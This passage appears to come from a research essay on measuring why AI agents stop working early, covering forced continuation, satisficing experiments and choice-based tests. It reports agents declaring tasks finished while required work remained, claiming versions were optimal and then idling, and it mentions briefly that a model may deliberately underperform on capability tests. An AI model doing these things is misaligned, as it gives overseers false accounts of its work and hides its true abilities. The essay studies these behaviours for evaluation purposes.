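Everitt and colleagues also tried to change the tendency by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first instruction led to taller towers and the second to shorter ones, especially with five blocks. Encouragement doesn't give a model any information about how to measure, so the improvement is fairly direct evidence of unused ability. Even with encouragement, though, the towers remained well below the ceiling.

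One rival explanation is that language models get worse as the text they are working on grows longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the whole task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organize the work themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

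The method assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together, since otherwise a planning failure would be counted as a failure to try. The logs showed that the models nearly always understood this, although in three of the four tasks the instructions had to include a hint that a first guess might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues also left out most runs that the model failed to finish within about a hundred steps, and they left out reasoning models altogether because these often invented the environment's replies.

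A more important assumption for detecting aspiration levels is that performance on a small task shows the model's full ability. The model also decides when to stop measuring in that task. In one of the separate tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings and submitted 9.26 cm for a block of 9.46 cm. More readings would probably have reduced the error, so the error partly reflects where the model chose to stop. A model that stops at a rough estimate in both the separate test and the full task would score 1. A score clearly below 1 is therefore good evidence that the agent could have done better, but a score of 1 doesn't rule that out. Requiring, say, twenty readings of each block in the separate test would give a better estimate of the model's full ability.

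The eight models are old, and later work has mostly used other measures. Arghal and colleagues compared the moves of the language model GPT-OSS-20B with the optimal moves on each grid. The share of optimal moves fell steadily as the grids became larger and had more walls, but it did not change significantly when the grid was rotated or mirrored. Either limited ability or a habit of putting too little effort into long problems would produce this pattern. Another comparison in the study comes closer to measuring the limit of the model's ability. On grids with two equally short routes, the model reached the goal in 75.5% of runs, and in 71.4% when a useless key lay on one of the routes. The walls were the same in both cases, so the first figure shows what the model can do on those grids, although with about a hundred pairs of runs the four-point difference could be chance.

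*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) also compares agents with their own abilities, by having them turn what they could do into a cheap artifact that would do it for them. In 48 of 60 runs, the artifact performed worse than the underlying model did when given the task directly. This doesn't prove that the agents could have done better, since perhaps no cheap artifact could match the model. Many runs also ended because the agent reached its limit of 5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. When the experimenters let the agents continue past that limit, some improved substantially, but the artifacts generally still fell short of the model.

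### Making the agent continue

Many tasks do not divide into parts that a tester can measure separately. Forced continuation avoids this problem. The tester waits until the agent declares it has finished, saves the result, removes the option to stop, and lets the agent keep working. If the result improves, the agent's ceiling is at least as high as the new result.

Agents have often stopped early on long tasks. In *MLE-bench* (2024), agents entered 75 machine-learning competitions with instructions to use the full 24 hours. Under two of the three scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools), they tended to finish early, sometimes within minutes. The third scaffold kept prompting the agent for improvements until time ran out or it had produced 500 versions. The scaffolds differed in too many other ways for their scores to show how much the extra work helped.

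Starace and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They gave agents up to 12 hours per paper and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, writing that the work was complete or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. They then tried three models in a variant that could not end its run.

| Model | Free to stop | Unable to stop, with new prompts |
|---|---|---|
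| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The variant also had new prompts, which encouraged the models to work in small steps, so the table does not isolate the effect of continuing. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude would have done well if they had changed only the option to stop. Extra hours alone probably explain little of o1's gain, since in a 36-hour run it made most of its progress in the first hour and ended at 26.0%. The table does show that o1 could do better than 13.2%, at least with some advice on how to organize the work.

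Agents in 2026 still stop early. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours to train a small language model for a particular test. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours. The experimenters abandoned a 20-hour version because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Among agents using the same scaffold, those that worked longer scored higher, but this doesn't show that the extra time helped, because an agent whose work is going well has more reason to continue. According to a note on the benchmark's leaderboard, quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), GPT-5.5 was prompted to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up. Only a comparison with unprompted runs would show how much the prompting helped.

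An agent that stops with time left may still have been unable to do better, so stopping early doesn't by itself show a low aspiration level. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. All of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the action limit, but its pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% when the experimenters gave it a verified route through the case. It could carry out the steps but usually hadn't found them, and an instruction to keep going might not have helped it find them. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), by contrast, 79% of unresolved runs ran out of time, so there was no early stop to explain in those runs.

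Cole and colleagues ran the cleanest recent continuation test. They took 192 finished results from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on two tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's code so that it starts with less memory. They then gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each result. The average score rose from 54.1 to 54.6, and the uncertainty around this gain includes zero. The new run had no memory of the earlier work, so the agent that had stopped might have used the hour better.

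The average change is small because larger gains and losses partly cancel out. The extra hour improved 54% of the results and made 25% worse. In most of the runs that got worse, the agent's score on its practice cases had held steady or risen, so it had no sign that it was doing worse on the hidden cases used for grading. The tester should save every version and grade the best one as well as the last. Otherwise, if the agent reaches a better result and then ruins it, the run will look like evidence that the agent had already reached the limit of its ability.

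On other tasks, Cole and colleagues obtained better results without forcing anything. When they told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, even though 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour deadline, it had typically stopped after about one hour. It could therefore have produced better designs within four hours than it did. But a longer deadline does not always bring out unused ability. On the same task, GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours and scored the same whether it was told it had eight hours or sixteen.

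An agent that cannot leave may also fill the time without working. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to work for a set length of time and examined 49 runs in which the model Astra finished on schedule. Near the end, Astra was still working in 11 of them and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents writing code for a graphics processor repeatedly declared their versions optimal and waited, despite restarts and prompts to continue. A flat score in such a run is weak evidence of the best the agent can do, so the tester has to read the logs and count only the time in which the agent tried something new. Extra time can improve scores greatly when an agent uses it. On one computer task in *AgentTime*, the model Fable stopped at a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100%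 when asked to work for 60.

### Able to do better, but for an unknown reason

Suppose the programming agent stops at a twofold speed-up but finds a threefold one when it has to continue. This rules out the capability ceiling, but satisfaction, cost, habit or random error could still explain the early stop. Random error remains possible because continuing gives a noisy maximizer a second chance. At a temperature of 1, a second independent choice raises its chance of delivering the threefold version from 67% to 89%, if it keeps the better result. To test whether continuing does more than add another draw, the tester can compare it with the better of two fresh runs that take the same total time.

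Asking the agent to continue can also change the aspiration level that the tester wants to measure. An agent that has just declared its work finished may take the request to mean that a twofold speedup isn't good enough, and aim higher. Wording such as "you have one more hour" implies this less strongly than "find a faster version", but the agent can tell from any request that somebody wants more work. Comparing the agent's performance on subtasks with its performance on the whole task avoids this problem, since the agent never learns that its result fell short.

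An agent may also underperform deliberately in a test of its abilities, in which case the measured ceiling is too low.

Everitt and colleagues measured how well models pursued the goal in the instructions, but they suggest that developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. For a model with those aims, measuring each block once could be a sensible compromise between a tall tower and a quick answer. It would then score 0.6 because of priced stopping, without making an error or regarding 16.5 cm as good enough.

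## Finding what makes the agent stop

Knowing that an agent could have done better doesn't explain why it stopped, and neither does the program it delivers. In one run, the agent may reach a twofold speed-up on its second attempt and stop at once, which suggests an aspiration level. In another, it may reach twofold on its second attempt, make three more attempts that fail, and stop because it always makes five, which suggests a fixed effort budget. Both runs end with the same program, so the tester has to record the whole search to tell them apart.

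### What a record of the search can show

Dean (2017) derives two predictions about such a record in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*. A satisficer takes the last option it looked at, unless it has looked at all of them, because finding an acceptable option ends the search. It also becomes more likely to stop as the best option it has found improves. Neither prediction holds for a searcher that decides beforehand how many options to examine.

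Dean checked these predictions against the browsing records of people who bought books online, assuming that each was looking for the lowest price for a particular book. Some people bought from a shop other than the last one they had visited, and the prices they had seen did not affect whether they kept searching. Both results favour a fixed number of looks. But the data have little statistical power, and Dean had to infer the prices at the other shops from recent purchases there. The buyers also paid $1.99 more on average than the lowest price among the shops they had visited, so they may have cared about something besides price, in which case the test used the wrong values.

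*A Satisficing Choice Model* reached the opposite conclusion using an experiment that recorded both the search and the choice. Its model treats a product as acceptable only if it passes on every feature that matters, so a strength in one cannot make up for a weakness in another. The data strongly supported a satisficing stopping rule. The model also predicted held-out choices better than a multinomial logit, which applies the softmax rule to a weighted sum of a product's features.

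### People choosing among sums of money

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, avoided the problem of unknown values by having students choose among sums of money, each written as a calculation in words, such as "seven plus two minus five plus one". The six treatments combined three or seven operations per calculation with 10, 20 or 40 calculations per round. The values averaged about $4 and could go up to $35, and the instructions showed how they were distributed.

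In the plain version of the task, only the final choice counted and there was no time limit. The 22 students missed the best sum in 38% of rounds, and their choices fell short of the best available amount by an average of $3.12 per round, or 17%. When they had to choose among 40 sums of seven operations each, they missed the best one in 65% of rounds.

The main experiment, with 76 other students, used what Caplin and colleagues call a choice-process design. Each round worked as follows:

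1. The student starts with an option worth $0 already selected.
2. For up to 120 seconds, the student can select any other option and switch as often as they like.
3. The computer picks a moment at random, with early moments more likely, and the option selected at that moment becomes the student's choice for the round.
4. The student learns which moment it was only when the round is over.

Because any moment might count, a student does best by keeping the best sum found so far selected. Researchers can therefore track the best value found so far from the clicks, without asking the student. In a survey afterwards, 58 of the 76 students said they had always kept their preferred option selected.

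If a student is satisficing, these clicks must meet two conditions. First, every switch must go to a more valuable option, since a student who works out one sum at a time and remembers the best has no reason to move to a worse one. Second, the student must continue while the selected option is below some threshold and stop once it is above that threshold.

*Search, Choice, and Revealed Preference* (2010), a companion paper by Caplin and Dean, explains how the conditions together can rule out behaviour that final choices alone cannot. Suppose someone selects option x and later switches to y. Continuing past x shows that x is below the threshold, and the switch shows that y is better. If the same person then ends with x in another round that also offers y, no fixed threshold can explain it, because someone who ends with an option below the threshold must have looked at everything, including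 y, and would have chosen y.

The first condition held well. For each student, Caplin and colleagues calculated the largest share of selections consistent with always switching upwards. This share was above 90% for almost 70% of the students. They kept the 68 students who scored higher on this measure than 95% of simulated students clicking at random.

For the second condition, they estimated one threshold per treatment. They assumed that a student holding an option worth v dollars stops with probability Φ(v − A), where A is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the threshold varies from decision to decision with a standard deviation of $1. They counted a student as having stopped only if the student pressed the submit button while a better option was still available, because a student who already held the best option may have kept looking and found nothing better.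 The table shows the estimated thresholds and, in brackets, the share of decisions to stop or continue that they explain. Deciding at random would give 50%.

| Number of options | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 (90%) | $6.36 (81%) |
| 20 | $11.18 (87%) | $9.95 (78%) |
| 40 | $15.54 (82%) | $10.84 (78%) |

A fixed search time explains the data much less well, because students didn't all stop at about the same time. Students whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took much longer. Search order also mattered, since about half the students worked down the screen from the top and were more likely to miss the best sum when it was near the bottom.

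Caplin and colleagues also tested the main rival explanation, that students look at every option but miscalculate. They modelled the miscalculations with the softmax rule and chose the error size that best fitted the final choices in each treatment. With forty three-operation sums, the errors had a standard deviation of $3.54, almost as much as the average sum was worth. Even with errors this large, the model predicted that students would miss the best of forty sums in 25% of rounds with three operations and 44% with seven. They actually missed it in 38% and 81%. Errors of that size would also have made students switch to worse options more often than they did. These results count against random error as the whole explanation, though students may well have made smaller errors as they searched.

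### Why the thresholds leave priced stopping open

The thresholds fell when the sums were harder and rose when there were more sums. If students stop when further search isn't worth the effort, their thresholds should fall for harder sums, which take more effort to work out. Nobody can observe how much effort a sum takes a student, so any single threshold in the table could be the reservation value for some level of effort.

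The threshold's rise with the number of options is harder to explain this way, since the reservation value doesn't depend on that number. In the plain version of the task, the estimated thresholds for three-operation sums were $10.05 with ten options and $16.38 with forty. Both could be reservation values only if working out one sum cost a student about 32 cents with ten options and 6 cents with forty, although the sums were equally hard. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may have applied a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking at more of a large selection helps people learn what is available.

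Another comparison counts against exact priced stopping. In the choice-process version, a later click is less likely to matter, so the gain from further search shrinks and a maximizer should lower its threshold as the round goes on. The clicks showed no sign of this. Among the comparisons that could contradict each model, 24% contradicted a fixed threshold and 32% contradicted a falling one. However, thresholds were lower in the choice-process version than in the plain version in four of the six treatments, as priced stopping predicts.

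The students therefore behaved as if they had a threshold, but it varied with their circumstances in ways that fit neither a fixed aspiration level nor an exact calculation of costs and gains. Someone testing software agents can learn more, because they can set and state the cost of an attempt.

### When language-model agents give up

*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) describes a language model that speeds up programs by transforming their loops and gives a stop command when it sees nothing else worth trying. The model often stopped too early, either after a large speedup or after repeated failures. The paper attributes the stops after a large speedup to caution, since another transformation might make the program slower, though they also look like satisfaction. A tester can check this by telling the agent that the system always keeps the fastest version. If caution was the reason, the agent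 should then continue.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied stopping after repeated failures in much more detail in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave agents questions that required two facts from a collection of ten paragraphs. An agent could search the collection, look up a keyword or submit an answer, with eight actions in total. In some runs the search tool failed silently by returning paragraphs that belonged to other questions. The failure lasted for the whole run, ended after one to three results, or began at the third result. After each result, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result had been useful, so that the question could not influence the agent itself.

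An agent that acts on these judgments should become more likely to answer as useless results accumulate. One test compares how often it answers after four or five useless results in a row with how often it answers after one or two, but this fails when the tool is broken from the start, because the number of useless results then equals the number of steps taken. A simulated agent that always answers at its sixth action, whatever it has seen, scores +0.50 on this test.

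Zhang and colleagues therefore compare different histories at the same step. Suppose four results have come back. In one group of runs, the agent judged all four useless. In the other, it judged the latest one useless but an earlier one useful. The time-matched contrast is the share of the first group that answers at this step minus the share of the second. Zhang and colleagues calculate this difference separately after three, four, five and six results and take a weighted average. They leave out the final action, where any agent has to answer or fail.

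An agent that stops after a fixed number of actions or at the deadline treats both groups alike, so its contrast is zero. In simulations, an agent that answered at its sixth action had a contrast of zero, and one that answered after five useless results in a row had a contrast of +0.38. An agent that needed seven useless results in a row also had a contrast of zero, because it almost always ran out of actions first. The contrast therefore can't be used to detect a threshold that the agent rarely reaches.

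The models identified the failures but rarely acted on them. The experimenters recorded some models' judgments, and those models called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. After five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When forced to answer at the same point, it answered 114 correctly. The next table shows this contrast for the four models tested in all the main conditions. In the last column, the scaffold forces the agent to answer after five useless results.

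| Model | No extra information | Told its budget | Told its budget and a price per call | Forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.33 |

A negative value can simply mean that agents answer more readily once they have found something useful. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by modeling the probability of answering at each step. For the three smaller models without extra information, each further useless result changed that probability by −0.02 to −0.01, compared with +0.15 to +0.17 when the scaffold enforced the rule. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted.

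When the smaller models were told they had eight actions, they usually answered on the eighth. To test whether the deadline caused this, Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget. The smaller models' median answer on a failing source moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, with no gain in success, while Qwen3-32B's moved only from the sixth to the seventh. With the original budget, the smaller models had scored about as well as they did under the enforced rule, or better, so their success rates alone could not have shown that the deadline determined when they stopped.

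The price condition tests priced stopping. A correct answer earned 1 point and each search or lookup deducted 0.05 points, yet the smaller models waited for the deadline. Continuing was a poor choice for them even without the deduction. After five useless results, an immediate answer was right 15–17% of the time, while continuing led to a right answer at most 7% of the time. The models' own estimates did not support misjudgment of these chances as the full explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering in 595 cases, but it answered in only 32 of them.

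### The same contrast for a goal met

Ignoring failure is compatible with having an aspiration level, because an agent might search until the deadline when nothing works and still stop at once when something does. For a programming agent, the same kind of contrast can test this. Let b be the best speed-up that the agent has measured so far and A the target. At each step t, take the runs that are still going and form two groups, one with b just above the target (say 2.0 to 2.1) and one with b just below it (1.9 to 2.0). The contrast is

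Δ = Σ w_t (share of the "above" group that stops − share of the "below" group that stops) / Σ w_t,

where the weight w_t = n_above × n_below / (n_above + n_below) gives more influence to steps at which both groups are large.

Matching by step matters because good results tend to come late. Suppose an agent ignores its results and stops with probability 10% at step 4 and 50% at step 8. At step 4, ten runs are above the target and fifty are below it. At step 8, fifty are above and ten are below. Across both steps, the agent stops in 26 of 60 cases above the target and 10 of 60 below it, which looks like a strong response to success. Within each step, it stops at the same rate above and below the target, so the contrast is zero.

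If an agent stops 50% of the time when it is above the target and 10% of the time when it is below, the contrast is 0.40. With twenty decisions in each group, the standard error is about 0.13, so a few dozen well-chosen decisions are enough to detect an effect of this size.

A jump at some value does not prove that the agent has an aspiration level, because a maximizer's stopping probability also jumps at its reservation value. The earlier searcher, which pays 2 per draw and has a reservation value of 80, has an expected gain from another draw of about 2.2 when its best offer so far is 79 and 1.8 when it is 81. If it makes softmax errors with a temperature of 1, it stops 45% of the time at 79 and 55% at 81, a contrast of only 0.10. The most important test is whether the jump follows the target. If the tester changes the stated target from 2.0 to 2.5 and leaves the payoffs and costs alone,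 the reservation value does not change, so a jump that moves to 2.5 shows that the agent uses the target as its standard.

Runs just above the target may also differ from runs just below it in other ways, such as containing easier programs. The tester can remove this problem by using the noise in the timings. If the same program sometimes measures 1.97 and sometimes 2.03, the tester can show the agent one of the two measurements at random. Any difference in stopping then comes from the number the agent saw.

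The tester also has to decide what counts as stopping. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied what coding agents do after their own tests pass. The model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In one scaffold, this accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, yet in 80–87% of them the agent submitted exactly the code it already had. An agent like this stops improving its work well before it ends the session, so a tester who records only the end of the session could miss its response to the passing tests. The tester should also record when the agent last changed its code. The time between that change and the end of the session may depend on the scaffold. In a second scaffold, which includes a review step before submission, the same model was much more likely to change its code after its tests passed.

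### Sessions without a deadline

A deadline gives an agent an obvious place to stop. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) removed it by asking coding agents to write programs that play games, including a small dungeon game, StarCraft II and Civilization, and telling them nothing about a budget or time limit. Each agent received a description of the game, an interface and an empty file, and decided for itself when to finish. Huang and Xiao recorded how 1,110 of these sessions ended across 19 games.

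The first step was to separate the sessions in which the agent had seen evidence of success. That evidence was one of the agent's own tests in which the program cleared at least 95% of the cases in the dungeon game, or several full-game wins in a row in StarCraft II. In 91% of the dungeon-game sessions, the agent never saw such evidence.

For agents that never saw success, the amount of text they read before stopping depended mainly on the model. Huang and Xiao measured this amount in tokens of new input over the whole session and call the fitted value an effective transcript budget. It ranged from about 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For six of the seven models they could compare across games, the median stopping points in different games were within 15% of each other, although individual sessions of the same model in the same game differed by a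 factor of two or three. The limit on how much text a model can hold at once does not fully explain these budgets, since most sessions ended before the scaffold had to condense earlier text.

This looks like a fixed effort budget. If the agents stopped when further progress no longer justified the effort, they should have stopped earlier in games where progress stalled sooner. But no visible sign of progress improved predictions of when they stopped once evidence of success was included. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's Civilization sessions were exceptions, running to as much as sixteen times its usual budget. Each company's models ran in that company's own scaffold, which may explain some of the differences between companies' models.

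Sessions in which the agent had seen success ended earlier, usually after some further polishing. Huang and Xiao describe this as a race in which the agent stops when its transcript budget runs out or when it has seen success and finished polishing, whichever comes first. This account predicted new sessions better than the budget alone for seven of the ten models. They devised it after seeing the data, but an analysis they had preregistered agreed with it.

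GPT-6 Astra was the exception. All 14 of its natural stops came after evidence of success, and after every failed test it edited the program and tested again. Its transcript budget, if it has one, is therefore still unknown.

Astra's stops are consistent with an aspiration level, but a very high one. Clearing 95% of the cases leaves little to improve, so a maximizer might stop there too if further search took even a little effort. A few wins in a row are weaker evidence that little improvement remains. At the hardest level of StarCraft II, three Astra sessions delivered programs that won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 hidden games, so an agent that stops after a winning streak may still have much to gain. To distinguish an aspiration level from maximizing, a tester would need to set a target well below the best possible result, such as winning half the games, and see whether Astra stops there.

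### A procedure for testing a new agent

The tester logs the search by saving the current version, the value that the agent measured, the time, the tokens used and the number of attempts after every command. The tester can recover much of this afterwards. Yang and colleagues re-ran the recorded commands without calling the model, saved the code after each one and scored every distinct version with hidden tests. The final code matched the original in 4,009 of 4,012 runs. The log needs to include the agent's own measurements as well as the true scores, because an agent can only respond to what it has seen. In Huang and Xiao's sessions, the agent's measurements typically ranged from 24 points too low to 19 points too high, depending on the model and game.

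**Fit the probability of stopping.** Each step of each run is one observation, in which the agent either stops or continues. A simple model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β₁ × (target reached) + β₂ × (best so far) + β₃ × (time used) + β₄ × (tokens used),

where p is the probability of stopping at this step and "target reached" is 1 or 0. A large β₁ means that stopping jumps at the target, whereas β₂ picks up a gradual response to better results. If only β₃ or β₄ is large, the agent is following a clock or a transcript budget. Runs that the scaffold cut off count as "continued" up to their last step, since the agent never chose to stop. It is safest to fit each model and task separately, because Huang and Xiao found that pooling them repeatedly produced conclusions that held for no single model and game.

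The fit can only suggest an explanation, because the best result so far, time and tokens all rise together during a run. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) similarly notes that the same run produces both the cost and the result, so a table of costs and results cannot show what the budget caused. To establish the cause, the tester has to assign the conditions at random.

The tester changes the target and the deadline separately, first raising the target from 2.0 to 2.5 with the same deadline, and then doubling the deadline with the same target. Payoffs and costs stay the same throughout, and the agent can always return to an earlier version.

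| What governs the stop | Higher target | Longer deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The stated target | Stops at a higher value | Same value |
| The agent's own aspiration level | Same value | Same value |
| A transcript budget | Same number of tokens | Same number of tokens |
| The deadline | Same time | Later stop |
| Priced stopping | Same value | Same value |

To reduce the number of runs, the tester can change the condition mid-session. Huang and Xiao paused sessions at a chosen point and continued each one in two branches that differed only in the test cases available to the agent. Fresh test cases led to a better program in all nine completed pairs with Claude Fable 5, by 12.4 points on average, but had no clear effect on two other models. A tester could likewise split a session just after the agent reaches a twofold speed-up, and set a target of 2.0 in one branch and 2.5 in the other. Both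 branches should receive a message of the same length, so that the interruption does not explain any difference between them.

A deadline may affect when an agent stops even if the agent doesn't use all the time allowed. Cole and colleagues gave six models time limits ranging from 1/128 of the normal time to the full amount. The GPT models used nearly all their time, while the Claude models stopped on their own after about the same share of each limit. A fixed amount of work cannot explain the Claude models' behavior, and neither can a fixed aspiration level, unless progress happened to slow in proportion to the limit. The tasks had no pass mark, so these results do not show whether a stated target would have overridden the deadline.

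These two changes cannot distinguish an agent's own aspiration level from priced stopping. Charging for each attempt should distinguish them, but only if the agent responds to the price, and the smaller models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not respond to it.

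## Finding which choices vary

When an agent ignores the penalty for each attempt, the tester can still give it the same choice many times. If its choices vary, it isn't a perfect maximizer, which would always take the best option. Variation alone doesn't show random error, though, because a satisficer's choices also vary with the order of its search. The tester therefore has to find out which choices vary. A satisficer's choices vary among good options but it reliably rejects bad ones, whereas a softmax chooser's choices vary whenever two options are close in value, even if both are bad.

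### A theorem about random search order

*Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) works out how a satisficer chooses when only its search order is random. The satisficer has a fixed aspiration level and a fixed ranking of the options, without ties. If no option on a menu reaches the aspiration level, it takes the best one.

Suppose the options are worth 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the aspiration level is 75. When the agent is offered 60 and 70, neither is acceptable, so it looks at both and always takes 70. When it is offered 70 and 90, it always takes 90. Its choice varies only when 80 and 90 are both offered, because it then takes whichever it sees first.

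Satisficing fits any choices if the search order is unrestricted, so Aguiar and colleagues require that every option on every menu have some chance of being searched first. The agent will then sometimes choose each acceptable option from every menu that contains it, which the tester can use to recognize acceptable options.

Let p(a, M) be the probability that the agent chooses option a from menu M. Let W be the set of options that it sometimes chooses from every menu on which they appear:

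W = {a : p(a, M) > 0 for every menu M that contains a}.

The choices fit the satisficing model exactly when they meet two conditions:

1. If a is not in W, then p(a, M) is either 0 or 1 for every menu M that contains a.
2. The choices reveal no cycle. If the agent sometimes chooses a when b is available, a counts as at least as good as b. If it also never chooses b from that menu, a counts as better. No chain of these comparisons may lead from an option back to itself if any link in it is "better".

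In words, choice varies only among satisfactory options, and is otherwise consistent with maximizing a fixed ranking.

An agent breaks the first condition if it picks 60 and 70 equally often when those are the only options, but always picks 90 when it is available. The variation suggests that 60 and 70 are both acceptable, but then the agent should sometimes pick 70 over 90. A maximizer that is indifferent between 60 and 70 would behave like this agent. An agent breaks the second condition if it always picks a over b, b over c and c over a, which neither an aspiration level nor indifference can explain.

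If both conditions hold, the tester can work out which options are acceptable and how the agent ranks the others. The tester can't work out how the agent ranks the acceptable options, because that ranking doesn't affect what the agent does. Testing every menu of two or three options is enough, which means ten menus when there are four options.

### Telling a satisficer from a softmax chooser

A softmax chooser also meets both conditions. It gives every option some probability, so W contains all of them and neither condition rules anything out. If the agent were satisficing, this would mean that every option is acceptable and the frequencies only reflect the search order. The tester can check this by shuffling the list. If 60 and 90 were both acceptable and each came first half the time, a satisficer would take each half the time, whereas a softmax chooser would usually take 90. The check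 assumes that the agent examines options in the order listed, or at least does not seek out the better one first. Shuffling also helps to meet the condition on search order. If 80 were always listed below 90, an agent reading from the top would never choose 80, even though it is acceptable.

The theorem also requires a fixed level. If the level varies from one choice to the next, as in the model of Sandorf and colleagues, the two conditions still hold but no longer identify it. For example, if the level varies but never falls below 50, the choices will look like those of an agent with a fixed level of 50 whose search favours the better options. If the level can fall to any value, the agent will choose each option some of the time, and the theorem cannot distinguish it from a softmax chooser.

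Choice frequencies can still separate them. The table compares how often four agents take the better of two options shown in random order. The softmax chooser takes the better option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the difference in value and T is the temperature. For the agent with a varying level, the level is at or below v with probability 1 / (1 + exp((75 − v)/5)).

| Options | Fixed level of 75 | Level varying around 75 | Softmax, temperature 10 | Softmax, payoffs doubled |
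|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 90 | 50% | 63% | 73% | 88% |
| 60 and 90 | 100% | 98% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 60 and 70 | 100% | 98% | 73% | 88% |

The softmax chooser picks the better option as often from 80 and 90 as from 60 and 70, because only the difference affects its choice. A satisficer takes the worse option if that option comes first and is acceptable at the time. Only the worse option's value matters, so the satisficer rejects 60 as often beside 70 as beside 90. A tester who tries only the first two pairs could confuse a softmax chooser with a satisficer whose level varies, but the third pair clearly separates them.

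Repeating each choice 100 times is enough to measure these differences. When the choice is 80 against 90, a fixed-level satisficer takes the 90 about 50 times and the softmax chooser about 73 times, so a cut-off at 62 choices of the 90 misclassifies each agent only about 1% of the time. When the choice is 60 against 90, the softmax chooser has a 99% chance of taking the 60 at least once, while an agent with a fixed level of 75 never does. In practice, an agent with a level may still slip occasionally, so a single choice of the 60 is evidence against a level but doesn't rule one out.

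Doubling all the payoffs changes the softmax chooser's frequencies. It doesn't change the satisficer's if its level also doubles, from 75 to 150 points. If the level stays at 75, the option that was worth 60 points is now worth 120 and becomes acceptable, so the satisficer takes it half the time even against the option that was worth 90.

### Improving an option that is already acceptable

Suppose an agent takes an 80 and a 90 about equally often. It may be satisfied with both, or it may barely distinguish them. In the improvement test, the tester makes one of the acceptable options better and checks whether the choice changes. If the tester raises the 90 to 120, an agent with an aspiration level of 75 still takes each option half the time, because it stops at the 80 whenever it sees that one first. The softmax chooser takes the better option 98% of the time.

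The tester usually doesn't know in advance which options the agent finds acceptable, so it is best to improve one option in steps while keeping the other fixed. Here the fixed option is worth 80, and the table shows how often each agent chooses the improving one.

| Value of the improving option | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 75 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
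| Softmax, temperature 10 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The satisficer's frequency of choosing the improving option jumps once, when that option becomes acceptable, and then stays flat. The test works only if the unchanged option is also acceptable. If the unchanged option were worth an unacceptable 60, the satisficer would choose anything worth more than 60 every time and look like a perfect maximizer. A flat stretch could also mean that the agent did not notice the improvement, so the tester should ask it separately which option is worth more.

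The neutral-option test lets the agent answer that it has no preference, so an agent that regards two options as equally good need not pick one at random. The tester should include a pair with an obvious winner, such as 60 and 90, because an agent that gives the neutral answer there too may simply tend to give neutral answers. It also helps to improve one option and ask again. An agent that saw 80 and 90 as a close call should drop the neutral answer when the 90 becomes a 120.

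However, an agent that states a preference between two options may still be a satisficer when it has to search, taking the first option that meets its aspiration level. Simon's house seller takes the first offer of $16,000 but would surely say that $25,000 is better.

### What language models do with forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required them to answer A or B. They fitted a model of noisy maximization to the answers, in which each outcome has an average value and a bell-shaped error. More capable language models had more decisive preferences, and the fitted values better predicted their choices not used in the fit. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

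A good fit doesn't rule out an aspiration level, because the fitted model can give all the acceptable outcomes the same value. The scarcity of cycles is better evidence against an aspiration level. If most outcomes met the agent's aspiration level and it chose among them at random, a quarter of the triples would form cycles.

Even the strongest models were undecided about some pairs of outcomes, and often chose the same letter regardless of which outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt does not allow a neutral answer. They found that counting such cases as 50–50 made the fitted values predict other choices better. But a satisficer that read the options from the top would also answer A every time if it found both acceptable.

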